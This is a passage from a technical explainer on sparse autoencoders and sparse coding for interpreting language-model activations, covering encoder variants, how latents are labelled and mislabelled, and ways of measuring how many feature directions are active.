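Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared ways of recovering the strengths. FISTA, a standard algorithm for sparse coding, starts with all strengths at zero for each input, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in rebuilding x and shrinks them towards zero. A sparse autoencoder instead calculates the strengths in one step, using an encoder with fixed weights. This is called amortised inference because the encoder is trained once and then reused for all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using the encoder's estimate instead of solving the problem separately for each input.

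The main tests used synthetic data with known directions and left certain combinations of features out of the training set. Given the true directions, FISTA predicted whether a chosen feature was above 0.5 with about 97% accuracy on the omitted combinations, for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features. Superposition itself therefore did not prevent accurate prediction. When FISTA also had to learn the directions, it reached 92% accuracy with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with larger dictionaries.

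The SAEs did worse. To test whether the encoder was the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions an SAE had learned and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. The correlation between recovered and true strengths stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the dictionary, because even a perfect search can't find the right strengths for the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, neither method learned good directions.

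The evidence against SAE encoders may not apply to all SAEs. Two of the SAE types activated about 90% of their latents, so they were barely sparse, and a stronger sparsity penalty during training might have helped. A type that keeps only a fixed number of latents learned good directions for 100 features and recovered their strengths about as well as FISTA with a learned dictionary. But the paper's appendix reports, contrary to the main text, that replacing the encoder consistently helped, so the encoder may be responsible for part of the gap.

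On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the differences were small. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on strengths from FISTA with a learned dictionary, 95.6% on the raw activations and 94.6% on the SAE's latents. These tasks don't omit known combinations of concepts, so they can't test the failure that the theory predicts. The results suggest that interference doesn't much hinder linear probes for these concepts, although a poor dictionary could also have hidden an advantage of sparse coding.

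Vompa's tests on Qwen3-4B, another language model, give little reason to expect more iterations alone to help. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from a one-step SAE increased its prediction loss by 0.100. When the strengths were refined jointly over 16 steps, the increase was 0.132. With matching pursuit, which selects one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, it was 0.041. Vompa's explanation is that a few very strong activations dominate in language models, and subtracting them first makes the weaker ones easier to find.

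## Finding directions without labels: sparse autoencoders

Probes, differences of means and swaps all require the researcher to name a concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activation vectors alone, and the researcher then has to work out what, if anything, each direction means.

### One vector through the encoder and decoder

The encoder calculates a strength f for each of the SAE's M latents, and the decoder uses these strengths to add up the latents' dictionary vectors:

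fi = ReLU(ei·x + ci)

x̂ = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + ... + fM·vM + b

Each latent has an encoder vector ei, a bias ci and a dictionary vector vi. The vector b is the same for every input, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. In the original design, training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fM)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the total strength. Researchers usually fix the length of the dictionary vectors at one, because halving the strengths and doubling the vectors would otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

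Suppose an SAE has learned the six directions from the toy case of "Canada", where x = (13, 9, 3, 4). Let its encoder vectors equal its dictionary vectors, let every bias ci be −3, and let b be zero.

| Latent | Projection of x | Projection plus bias | Strength f |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| noun | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| starts with C | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| food | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| colour | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
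| past tense | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The decoder returns 12·(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2·(0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (8.8, 8.4, 1.2, 1.6). The SAE has activated the right three latents, because the biases removed the false readings for food, colour and past tense. But the biases also subtracted 3 from each correct strength, so the squared error is 27.

Under the L1 penalty, this mistake lowers the loss. With λ = 6, the loss is 27 + 6 × 16 = 123. The correct strengths of 15, 5 and 5 would rebuild x perfectly but give a loss of 6 × 25 = 150. In general, the loss for a single latent with true strength s is lowest at s − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks both strong and weak activations.

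### Sparsity without shrinkage

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest readings for each activation vector, setting the rest to zero. For "Canada" with k = 3 and no biases, this leaves readings of 15, 5 and 5, which reconstruct the vector exactly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether a comma or a technical term.

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, shares the budget across a batch of tokens. Suppose the budget averages two latents per token, and the batch contains "Canada", with top readings of 15, 5 and 5, and a comma, with top readings of 6 and 1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings in the batch, so "Canada" gets three latents and the comma gets one. TopK with k = 2 would have dropped one of the correct latents for "Canada" and kept the comma's reading of 1. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold,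 estimated in advance, so that a token's latents no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. A threshold of 4 would again give 15, 5 and 5 for "Canada". In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) combine this rule with a loss that adds λ for each active latent, whatever its strength, so shrinking a latent that stays active doesn't reduce the penalty. They train the thresholds with an approximate gradient, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents the same and the penalty's true gradient is then zero.

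No variant is best at everything. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Comparisons of BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B gave mixed results when measured by how much the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions. With every variant, researchers must also decide how many latents should be active.

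All four variants calculate the strengths in one step, although experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that this can reduce accuracy. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose a one-step encoder because they worried that an iterative search might recover features the model cannot access. An SAE is built much like the model's own feed-forward layers, so it should have similar abilities.

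### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The method became prominent through results in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They measured how well a short description of each latent predicted when it would activate, and did the same for single entries of the activation vector, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The latents scored much higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the independent components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

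Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the strengths of latents in the Mary-and-John task with their strengths in a sentence containing a different name. They needed to replace fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's prediction equally close to its prediction for the other sentence. This result doesn't depend on anyone's description of the latents, but it covers only one simple task.

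Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer and applied their SAEs to the 512 neurons of its feed-forward network instead of the residual stream. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

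In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

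One latent in the largest SAE responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when researchers clamped the latent, or held its strength fixed, at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered such a version to the public, and the company's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies came to focus on the bridge.

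A latent for errors in code is better evidence, because the researchers tried to disprove their own description of it. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it was not detecting typos in general. It also fired on division by zero and invalid arguments, so it was not limited to misspelt code. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to a negative value, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have given without its bug.

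A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported a TopK SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The reconstruction therefore left out a good deal of what GPT-4 uses. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which is less informative because its zero point is the model's performance with the residual stream set to zero. That damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

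Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024 because outside researchers could not inspect Claude or GPT-4, and few of them could afford to train large SAEs. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest one. Training the whole set took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers all the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

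### How a latent gets its label

An SAE outputs numbered latents without names. To name one, a researcher collects the passages on which it was most active and looks for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for 30 million latents, so language models name most of them, following a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. One model reads a latent's strongest examples and writes a description. A model then uses only this description to predict how active the latent will be on each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

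Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents of one dictionary, an arbitrary choice, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring latent is described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, so a high score does not mean that a latent has a single meaning.

Newer versions of the procedure replace the correlation with simpler tasks for a judge model. In detection, the judge uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

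Other tests don't need a description. Gao and colleagues took 61 labelled classification datasets and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. They also checked whether removing a latent changed the model's scores for only a few possible next tokens. The classification test takes little compute but, as they acknowledge, it requires knowing in advance which features a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues combined several kinds of test in SAEBench (2025) to compare SAEs on more than reconstruction and sparsity. SAEBench scores descriptions automatically and tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a concept, whether a general latent fails to activate in cases where a more specific one activates instead, and whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact.

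### Strongest examples and typical ones

The examples that activate a latent most strongly may not be typical of the text that activates it. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic latent were Arabic, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this latent's name creates a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

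Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the strongest activations have the greatest influence on the model. Both points can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent fires on 1,000 tokens. Fifty are about the bridge and have strength 10, and the other 950 are about other things and have strength 0.5. Then 95% of its activations are unrelated to the bridge, but the bridge tokens account for about 95% of the sum of the squared strengths. The name fairly summarizes what the latent mostly adds to the reconstruction, but it would badly mislead someone who treated every non-zero activation as a mention of the bridge. It is also not certain that strong activations matter most. Bricken and colleagues considered this well supported in their one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is almost linear, but conceded that they had no conclusive argument for larger models.

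A label can fail in two ways, for which the papers use overlapping terms.

| Question | As a property of the latent | As a property of the description |
|---|---|---|
| When the latent fires, does the description fit the text? | specificity | recall |
| When the description fits the text, does the latent fire? | sensitivity | precision |

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked latents on a scale from 0 to 3. They did not find a rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale. The automatic scores also leave sensitivity unmeasured. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered every activation, but it also fits many passages on which the unit was silent. If the unit fired on 20 of 200 instances of "stop", the description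 would have 100% recall but only 10% precision.

To measure both, Gao and colleagues used token patterns as explanations, which a computer can check without a language model. They made the patterns by cutting each activating passage to the shortest ending that still produced at least half the activation, then testing which of the remaining tokens could be replaced by anything. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent, but 0.06 and 0.05 for another. The second latent may still have a clear meaning, since token patterns can't express something like sarcasm.

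De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, measured how much strong examples leave out. They trained a language model to write passages that match a given direction as closely as possible, and tested it on 512 latents from Qwen3.6-27B. For about 30% of the latents, the best of eight written passages produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so a latent's top corpus examples may be far from its real maximum. But descriptions based on the written passages recognised only 38% of unseen passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on the corpus. The descriptions based on written passages also accepted fewer wrong passages, so they were accurate but too narrow. This may be partly because the written passages were less varied than the corpus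 ones, but choosing more varied ones did not close the gap.

Better sampling can fix some of this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws examples from every quarter of a latent's activation range as well as from the top, and tests the descriptions on separate articles. Its harder test adds passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar dictionary vector is active. A description as broad as "stop" should do badly on these.

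### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) repeated parts of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B, using a public SAE with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Much of the replication worked. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

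Other labels did not match what the latents responded to. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for "Morocco" fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, mainly responded to words after "cup of" or "drank". It fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.

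They also compared five latents in layer 18 whose labels all mentioned coffee. For each label, they chose ten words that fitted it especially well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. If the labels captured the differences between the latents, each latent should have responded most to the words chosen for its label, but there was no such pattern.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate problems and say that these are not a representative sample, so we can't use the study to estimate how many labels are wrong. They conclude that latents for character sequences undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. But the coffin example is also consistent with a latent that represents a real feature of the model and has the wrong label. Layer 29 is near the end of the network, where the model has to predict the next token, and "coff" is a token. Suppressing the latent removed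 the word "coffin" but kept the idea of a coffin, as we would expect if the latent represents the token.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes similar failures in labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. One label referred to instructions for web development, but passages written to fit it did not activate the latent, which responded to the programming language Dart. Another label referred to verbs in the third person singular, but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases serve to promote a competing method, but writing new text from a label and checking whether the latent fires is a sound and simple test.

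Many labels are never tested this way. *SAGE* (2025) points out that methods which write a description in a single pass don't check it, and miss latents that respond to several unrelated patterns. *SAGE* instead proposes several explanations and tests each in turn. *DECODE* (2026) notes that no latent comes with a correct explanation to compare against, and that different explainer models often contradict each other about the same latent. Average scores are also of limited use for choosing between SAEs, because they rarely show statistically significant differences between architectures, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

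### What a readable reconstruction establishes

An SAE that rebuilds activation vectors accurately from a few latents describes those vectors compactly, but this doesn't show that the model stores its features along the directions in the SAE's dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could place one at every point in the space, activate exactly one per token and rebuild every vector perfectly, yet reveal nothing about how the model is organised.

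Readable labels make this extreme case an unlikely description of real SAEs, but the labels could also reflect patterns in the text itself. An SAE could pick these up from the activation vectors even if no later layer used them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores can be similar for trained and randomly initialised transformers. Bricken and colleagues recognised that their SAE might have learned patterns in the text that the model didn't use, so they ablated the Arabic latent. The SAE had no access to the model's output during training, so the ablation's effect on Arabic predictions is independent evidence that the model uses something along that direction.

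Clamping, like other steering with large values, is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses a latent. But clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent produced behaviour that fit its label, which a list of top examples cannot show.

The reconstruction error can also distort such experiments. If a researcher changes one latent and passes the edited reconstruction on to the next layer, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to capture. With 65% of the variance explained, that could be a third of the variation in x, and the damage may look like an effect of the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back. Setting latent i to a strength of c then gives

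x' = x + (c − fi)·vi

which is ordinary steering along vi. In the toy SAE, setting "country" to zero this way subtracts 12·(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) from x and leaves (5.8, −0.6, 3, 4). The projection on the country direction falls from 15 to 3, not to zero, because the L1 penalty had shrunk the latent's strength. A model that still treats "Canada" as a country after this edit may therefore be using the part of the concept that the SAE missed.

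## Measuring how many directions are occupied

The fourth claim, that nearly all strengths are zero at any one token, is about how many directions are occupied. There are several ways to count these directions, and they can give very different results for the same activation vectors.

### Counting by token and by latent

The table gives invented strengths for the six latents of the toy SAE on four tokens.

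| Latent | "Canada" | "coffee" | "bread" | "ran" | Firing density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| noun | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| starts with C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| food | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| past tense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25% |
| Number active | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weighted count | 1.67 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | |

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, here 9/4 = 2.25. Firing density is the share of tokens on which a given latent is active. "Colour" has a density of zero, so it is a dead latent, while "noun" is a dense one. A latent may be dead only because the sample is too small, since the word "blue" would activate "colour". Calling a latent dead therefore means little without stating the number of tokens sampled.

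The densities in the last column add up to 225%, or 2.25, which equals L0 because both are calculated from the same non-zero entries. Since L0 depends only on the sum of the densities, very different dictionaries can have the same L0. If 32,768 latents have an L0 of 200, each might fire on about 0.6% of tokens, or 100 of them might fire on every token and the rest on only about 0.3% each.

The weighted count is the sum of the latents' strengths on a token divided by the largest strength. It equals the ordinary count when all active latents are equally strong, and weak latents add little to it. If a noisy method gave "Canada" ten spurious latents with strengths of 0.1, the ordinary count would rise from 3 to 13, but the weighted count would rise only from 1.67 to 1.73.

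Strengths can also show how evenly a dictionary is used over a whole text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, calculate each latent's share p of the total activation, take the entropy of these shares, and convert it into an equivalent number of equally used latents:

N = e^(−sum of p·log p)

Four latents with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6 equally used ones. Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B, each with 65,536 latents and a budget of 128 active ones. By this measure, an SAE trained to predict a neighbouring passage used its dictionary more than five times as evenly as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. L0 would not have shown this difference, because both SAEs had the same budget.

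### Two hundred active latents

An L0 of 200 is realistic for Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. 200 active latents are 0.6% of a dictionary of 32,768 latents, but equal to 8.7% of the number of dimensions.

The smaller percentage is misleading because it depends on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary were ten times as large, the same 200 latents would be only 0.06% of it, even though the activation vectors had not changed. Also, 2,304 suitable directions, or 7% of the dictionary, are enough to rebuild any vector in this space exactly, even one with no sparse structure. The realistic maximum is therefore 7% rather than 100%.

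The number of dimensions is a better standard, and interference depends mainly on the ratio of active features to dimensions. By this standard, 200 active features is sparse, but not extremely so. In the earlier calculation, 200 equally strong features along random directions produced thousands of false readings in every vector.

Unequal strengths would make this less of a problem. Suppose 20 features have strength 10 and 180 have strength 1. The weighted count is then 38, and the interference has a standard deviation of about 1. A later layer could easily find the 20 strong features by projection, but it couldn't reliably read the other 180 occupied directions this way because their features are only about as strong as the interference.

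### Sparse neurons are a separate finding

Transformers are also sparse in the hidden neurons of their feed-forward networks, and this sparsity can be measured without a dictionary. If these neurons use ReLU, many of their outputs are exactly zero. Li, You and colleagues (2023) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that only about 3% of these neurons were active per token in T5-Base, a text model, and 6.3% in a vision transformer. About half of T5's neurons were active before training, so the sparsity developed during training, although the training objective didn't reward it.

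Researchers can count active neurons without learning a dictionary or choosing a sparsity level, so the counts measure a property of the networks. But a neuron is not a concept direction and may respond to several unrelated features. The residual stream has no ReLU, and its entries are not sparse. For example, the vector for "Canada", (13, 9, 3, 4), contains no zeros, although it occupies only three directions.

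Sparse firing doesn't require meaningful concepts. When Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer on images with random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They suspect that the training process, rather than the data, causes this sparsity.

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) show why a count per token should be paired with a count over a longer text. Their six-layer model had 32,768 neurons in each feed-forward network.

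| Share of neurons active | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| On an average token | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| At least once in 8,192 tokens | 13.3% | 95.6% |

Activity on a single token looks similar in the two layers, but the first layer reuses a small group of neurons across tokens while the last spreads its activity over nearly all of them. Dividing the first row by the second shows that a neuron in use fires on about 31% of tokens in the first layer and about 3% in the last.

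Wild and Anderson also tested whether inactive neurons were really dead. After 50,000 of the million training steps, they took the neurons that had not fired in one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy showed no statistical difference, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse.

Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in a layer of T5, using a sample of 409,600 tokens. The larger sample explains little of this difference, because 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, and 8,192 tokens would almost certainly have been enough to detect them. The number of unused neurons evidently varies between models.

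### A direct test of sparse directions

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested the claim that concepts are represented as directions. They decomposed activation vectors from small language models into sparse sums and compared the results with those for data of known sparsity.

Their loss has the same form as the original SAE's, with λ weighting the L1 penalty. They replaced the one-step encoder with a procedure much like matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time. The procedure subtracts λ/2 from each projection to get the strength, and stops when no further strength would be positive.

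Deng and colleagues considered four measures of success:

- the average number of non-zero strengths;
- the final value of the loss;
- the average coefficient norm, which is the weighted count with both the sum and the largest strength averaged over all vectors before dividing (17.5/11.25, or about 1.6, for the four tokens in the table);
- the normalized loss, which is the final loss divided by λ times the average largest strength.

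For "Canada", let λ be 1.5, a tenth of the largest strength, which is roughly the ratio that worked best for them. If the dictionary rebuilds the vector exactly, the normalized loss is (1.5 × 25)/(1.5 × 15) = 1.67, the same as the weighted count. A squared error of 4.5 would add 4.5/22.5 = 0.2. The measure therefore penalizes a decomposition that keeps the number of directions low by leaving out part of the vector. The raw loss is less useful because it also changes when all the vectors get longer.

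To check the measures, Deng and colleagues generated vectors in 256 dimensions from 1,024 random directions. They controlled how many directions were active on average and drew each active direction's strength uniformly between 0 and 1. An active direction therefore counts as half on average, so data with 20 active directions should give a weighted count of about 10. The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss matched the correct weighted count up to about 20, or about 40 active directions, and then levelled off. The plain count of non-zero strengths was too high.

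They then tested whether the measures could identify data that is not a sparse sum, using three kinds of vectors: Gaussian ones, Gaussian ones rescaled so that a few are extremely long, and ones whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss distinguished all three from sparse data. The number of non-zero strengths did not reliably identify the vectors with extreme lengths, and the raw loss did not reliably identify the Gaussian ones.

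The test becomes less reliable as superposition increases, because when a space holds many more features than dimensions, a sum of those features begins to look Gaussian. Deng and colleagues tried up to eight features per dimension and warn that the measures may work less well with many more. A dictionary of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B already has 14 latents per dimension.

They first applied the normalized loss to the token embeddings of three groups of small models: BERT, TinyStories, and GPT-Neo with GPT-2. In every case, the loss was much lower than for Gaussian vectors and fell within the range where it had been accurate on synthetic data. It also grew more slowly than the embedding size. Many of the directions were interpretable. For example, the three strongest for the token "season" concerned television episodes, the seasons of the year and lengths of time.

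This supports sparsity, but a Gaussian is a weak baseline. If embeddings formed 1,000 tight clusters, a dictionary with one direction per cluster would give a count of about one active feature, whether or not the embeddings were sums of shared features. Embeddings also contain nothing from the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the normalized loss estimates the number of active features only if one already assumes that the vectors are sparse linear sums.

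Deng and colleagues also decomposed the activations of four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia, explaining at least 98% of the variance in every layer. The vectors were sparsest at the embeddings, and the measured number of active features rose with depth before falling in the last layers. They suggest that the middle layers detect more high-level features and the last ones keep only what is needed for the prediction.

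The study used the same λ for every layer of a given model because there was too little computing power to adapt it. A fixed λ is a weaker penalty where activation vectors are longer, so longer vectors in the middle layers could also have raised the count and so explain part of this pattern. BERT learns to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text, so its last layers may differ from those of later chatbots.

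### When the experimenter chooses L0

SAEs exist for much larger models, but their L0 values are not the same kind of measurement, and a low L0 is not in itself a discovery, because researchers control it. They set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, and indirectly through λ with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose their 128 active latents before training.

The reconstruction error at a given L0 depends on the data, so researchers usually plot error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the smaller error at the same L0. In doing so, they treat L0 as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions.

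An example with two perpendicular features, A and B, shows why. Suppose A occurs alone on 40% of tokens, A and B occur together on another 40%, neither occurs on the rest, and active features have strength 1. An SAE has two latents but may activate only one per token. If its latents point along A and B, it must leave out one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the second latent instead points halfway between A and B, the SAE reconstructs every vector perfectly but has no latent for B.

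Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. One of their toy models has five perpendicular features, with two active on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature that tends to occur with them.

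When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead, and without correlations there was no mixing. The negative case is worrying for language models because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. In their example, a latent for French poetry could end up containing a bit of "not Harry Potter".

A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The researchers compared two SAEs held to an L0 of 5, one of which had the 50 correct directions built in.

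| SAE with an L0 of 5 | Directions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | wrong | 2.73 |
| Built from the true features | correct | 4.88 |

Anyone who compared the two dictionaries by reconstruction would reject the correct one. For a case with two features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct directions are not a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low, so training does not settle on them, wherever it starts.

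An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many remained correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. Setting L0 too high therefore seems safer than setting it too low, at least in this toy model.

### Looking for the correct value in real models

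The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that requires only the dictionary. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their dictionary vectors point in more similar directions. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of different latents:

c = average of |cos(vi, vj)|

In the toy model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions, which forces their directions to overlap. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result, and their L0 also tended to settle near 11 over a wide range of λ.

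They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 classification tasks, using classifiers limited to a few latents, and performance peaked near the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this result is right, much published work relies on latents that mix several features.

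The agreement between the two tests is the best evidence for a figure near 200, because the classification tasks use labels that were not used to train the dictionary. But 200 is a rough estimate at best. In Gemma's layer 5, the curve has a long, shallow stretch above the elbow, and the minimum is somewhere in that stretch. In layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK but closer to 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

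A given SAE may not have a single correct L0 either. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed. The researchers suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others, since latents don't necessarily all need the same threshold.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the toy SAE had room for only 25 of the 50 features, c was lowest near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The elbow near 200 may therefore reflect only the features that a dictionary of 32,768 latents can hold, and the elbow may be higher for a larger dictionary.

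A low c is also evidence of correct directions only if the model's own directions are nearly perpendicular. If the directions for related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" overlap in the model, a dictionary that reproduces them will have a higher c than one that makes them closer to perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also assume that features are linear. They ask how sparse the sum of feature directions is, so their result can't confirm that activations are such a sum.

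### Directions that are occupied most of the time

An average L0 doesn't show how often each direction is occupied. SAEs are meant to find rare, specific concepts, but many contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some researchers have treated these latents as a fault of training and tried to remove them with extra penalties. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and argue that dense latents reflect real signals present in most activation vectors.

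In their main experiment, they took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and removed the component in that subspace from every activation vector. A new SAE trained on the remainder had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE had many more dense latents. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, both new SAEs should have had many.

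Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a signal that varies in both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues looked for such pairs by multiplying the cosine between two latents' encoder vectors by the cosine between their dictionary vectors. Exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent.

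Because of these pairs, firing densities can make a direction look occupied much less often than it is. If a signal is positive on 45% of tokens and negative on another 45%, the SAE has two latents that each fire on 45% of tokens, but the line they share is occupied on 90%.

Sun and colleagues sort the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
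| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is prominent in the current text |
| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on the score of any next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of possible next tokens |
| Principal component | The direction along which activation vectors vary most |

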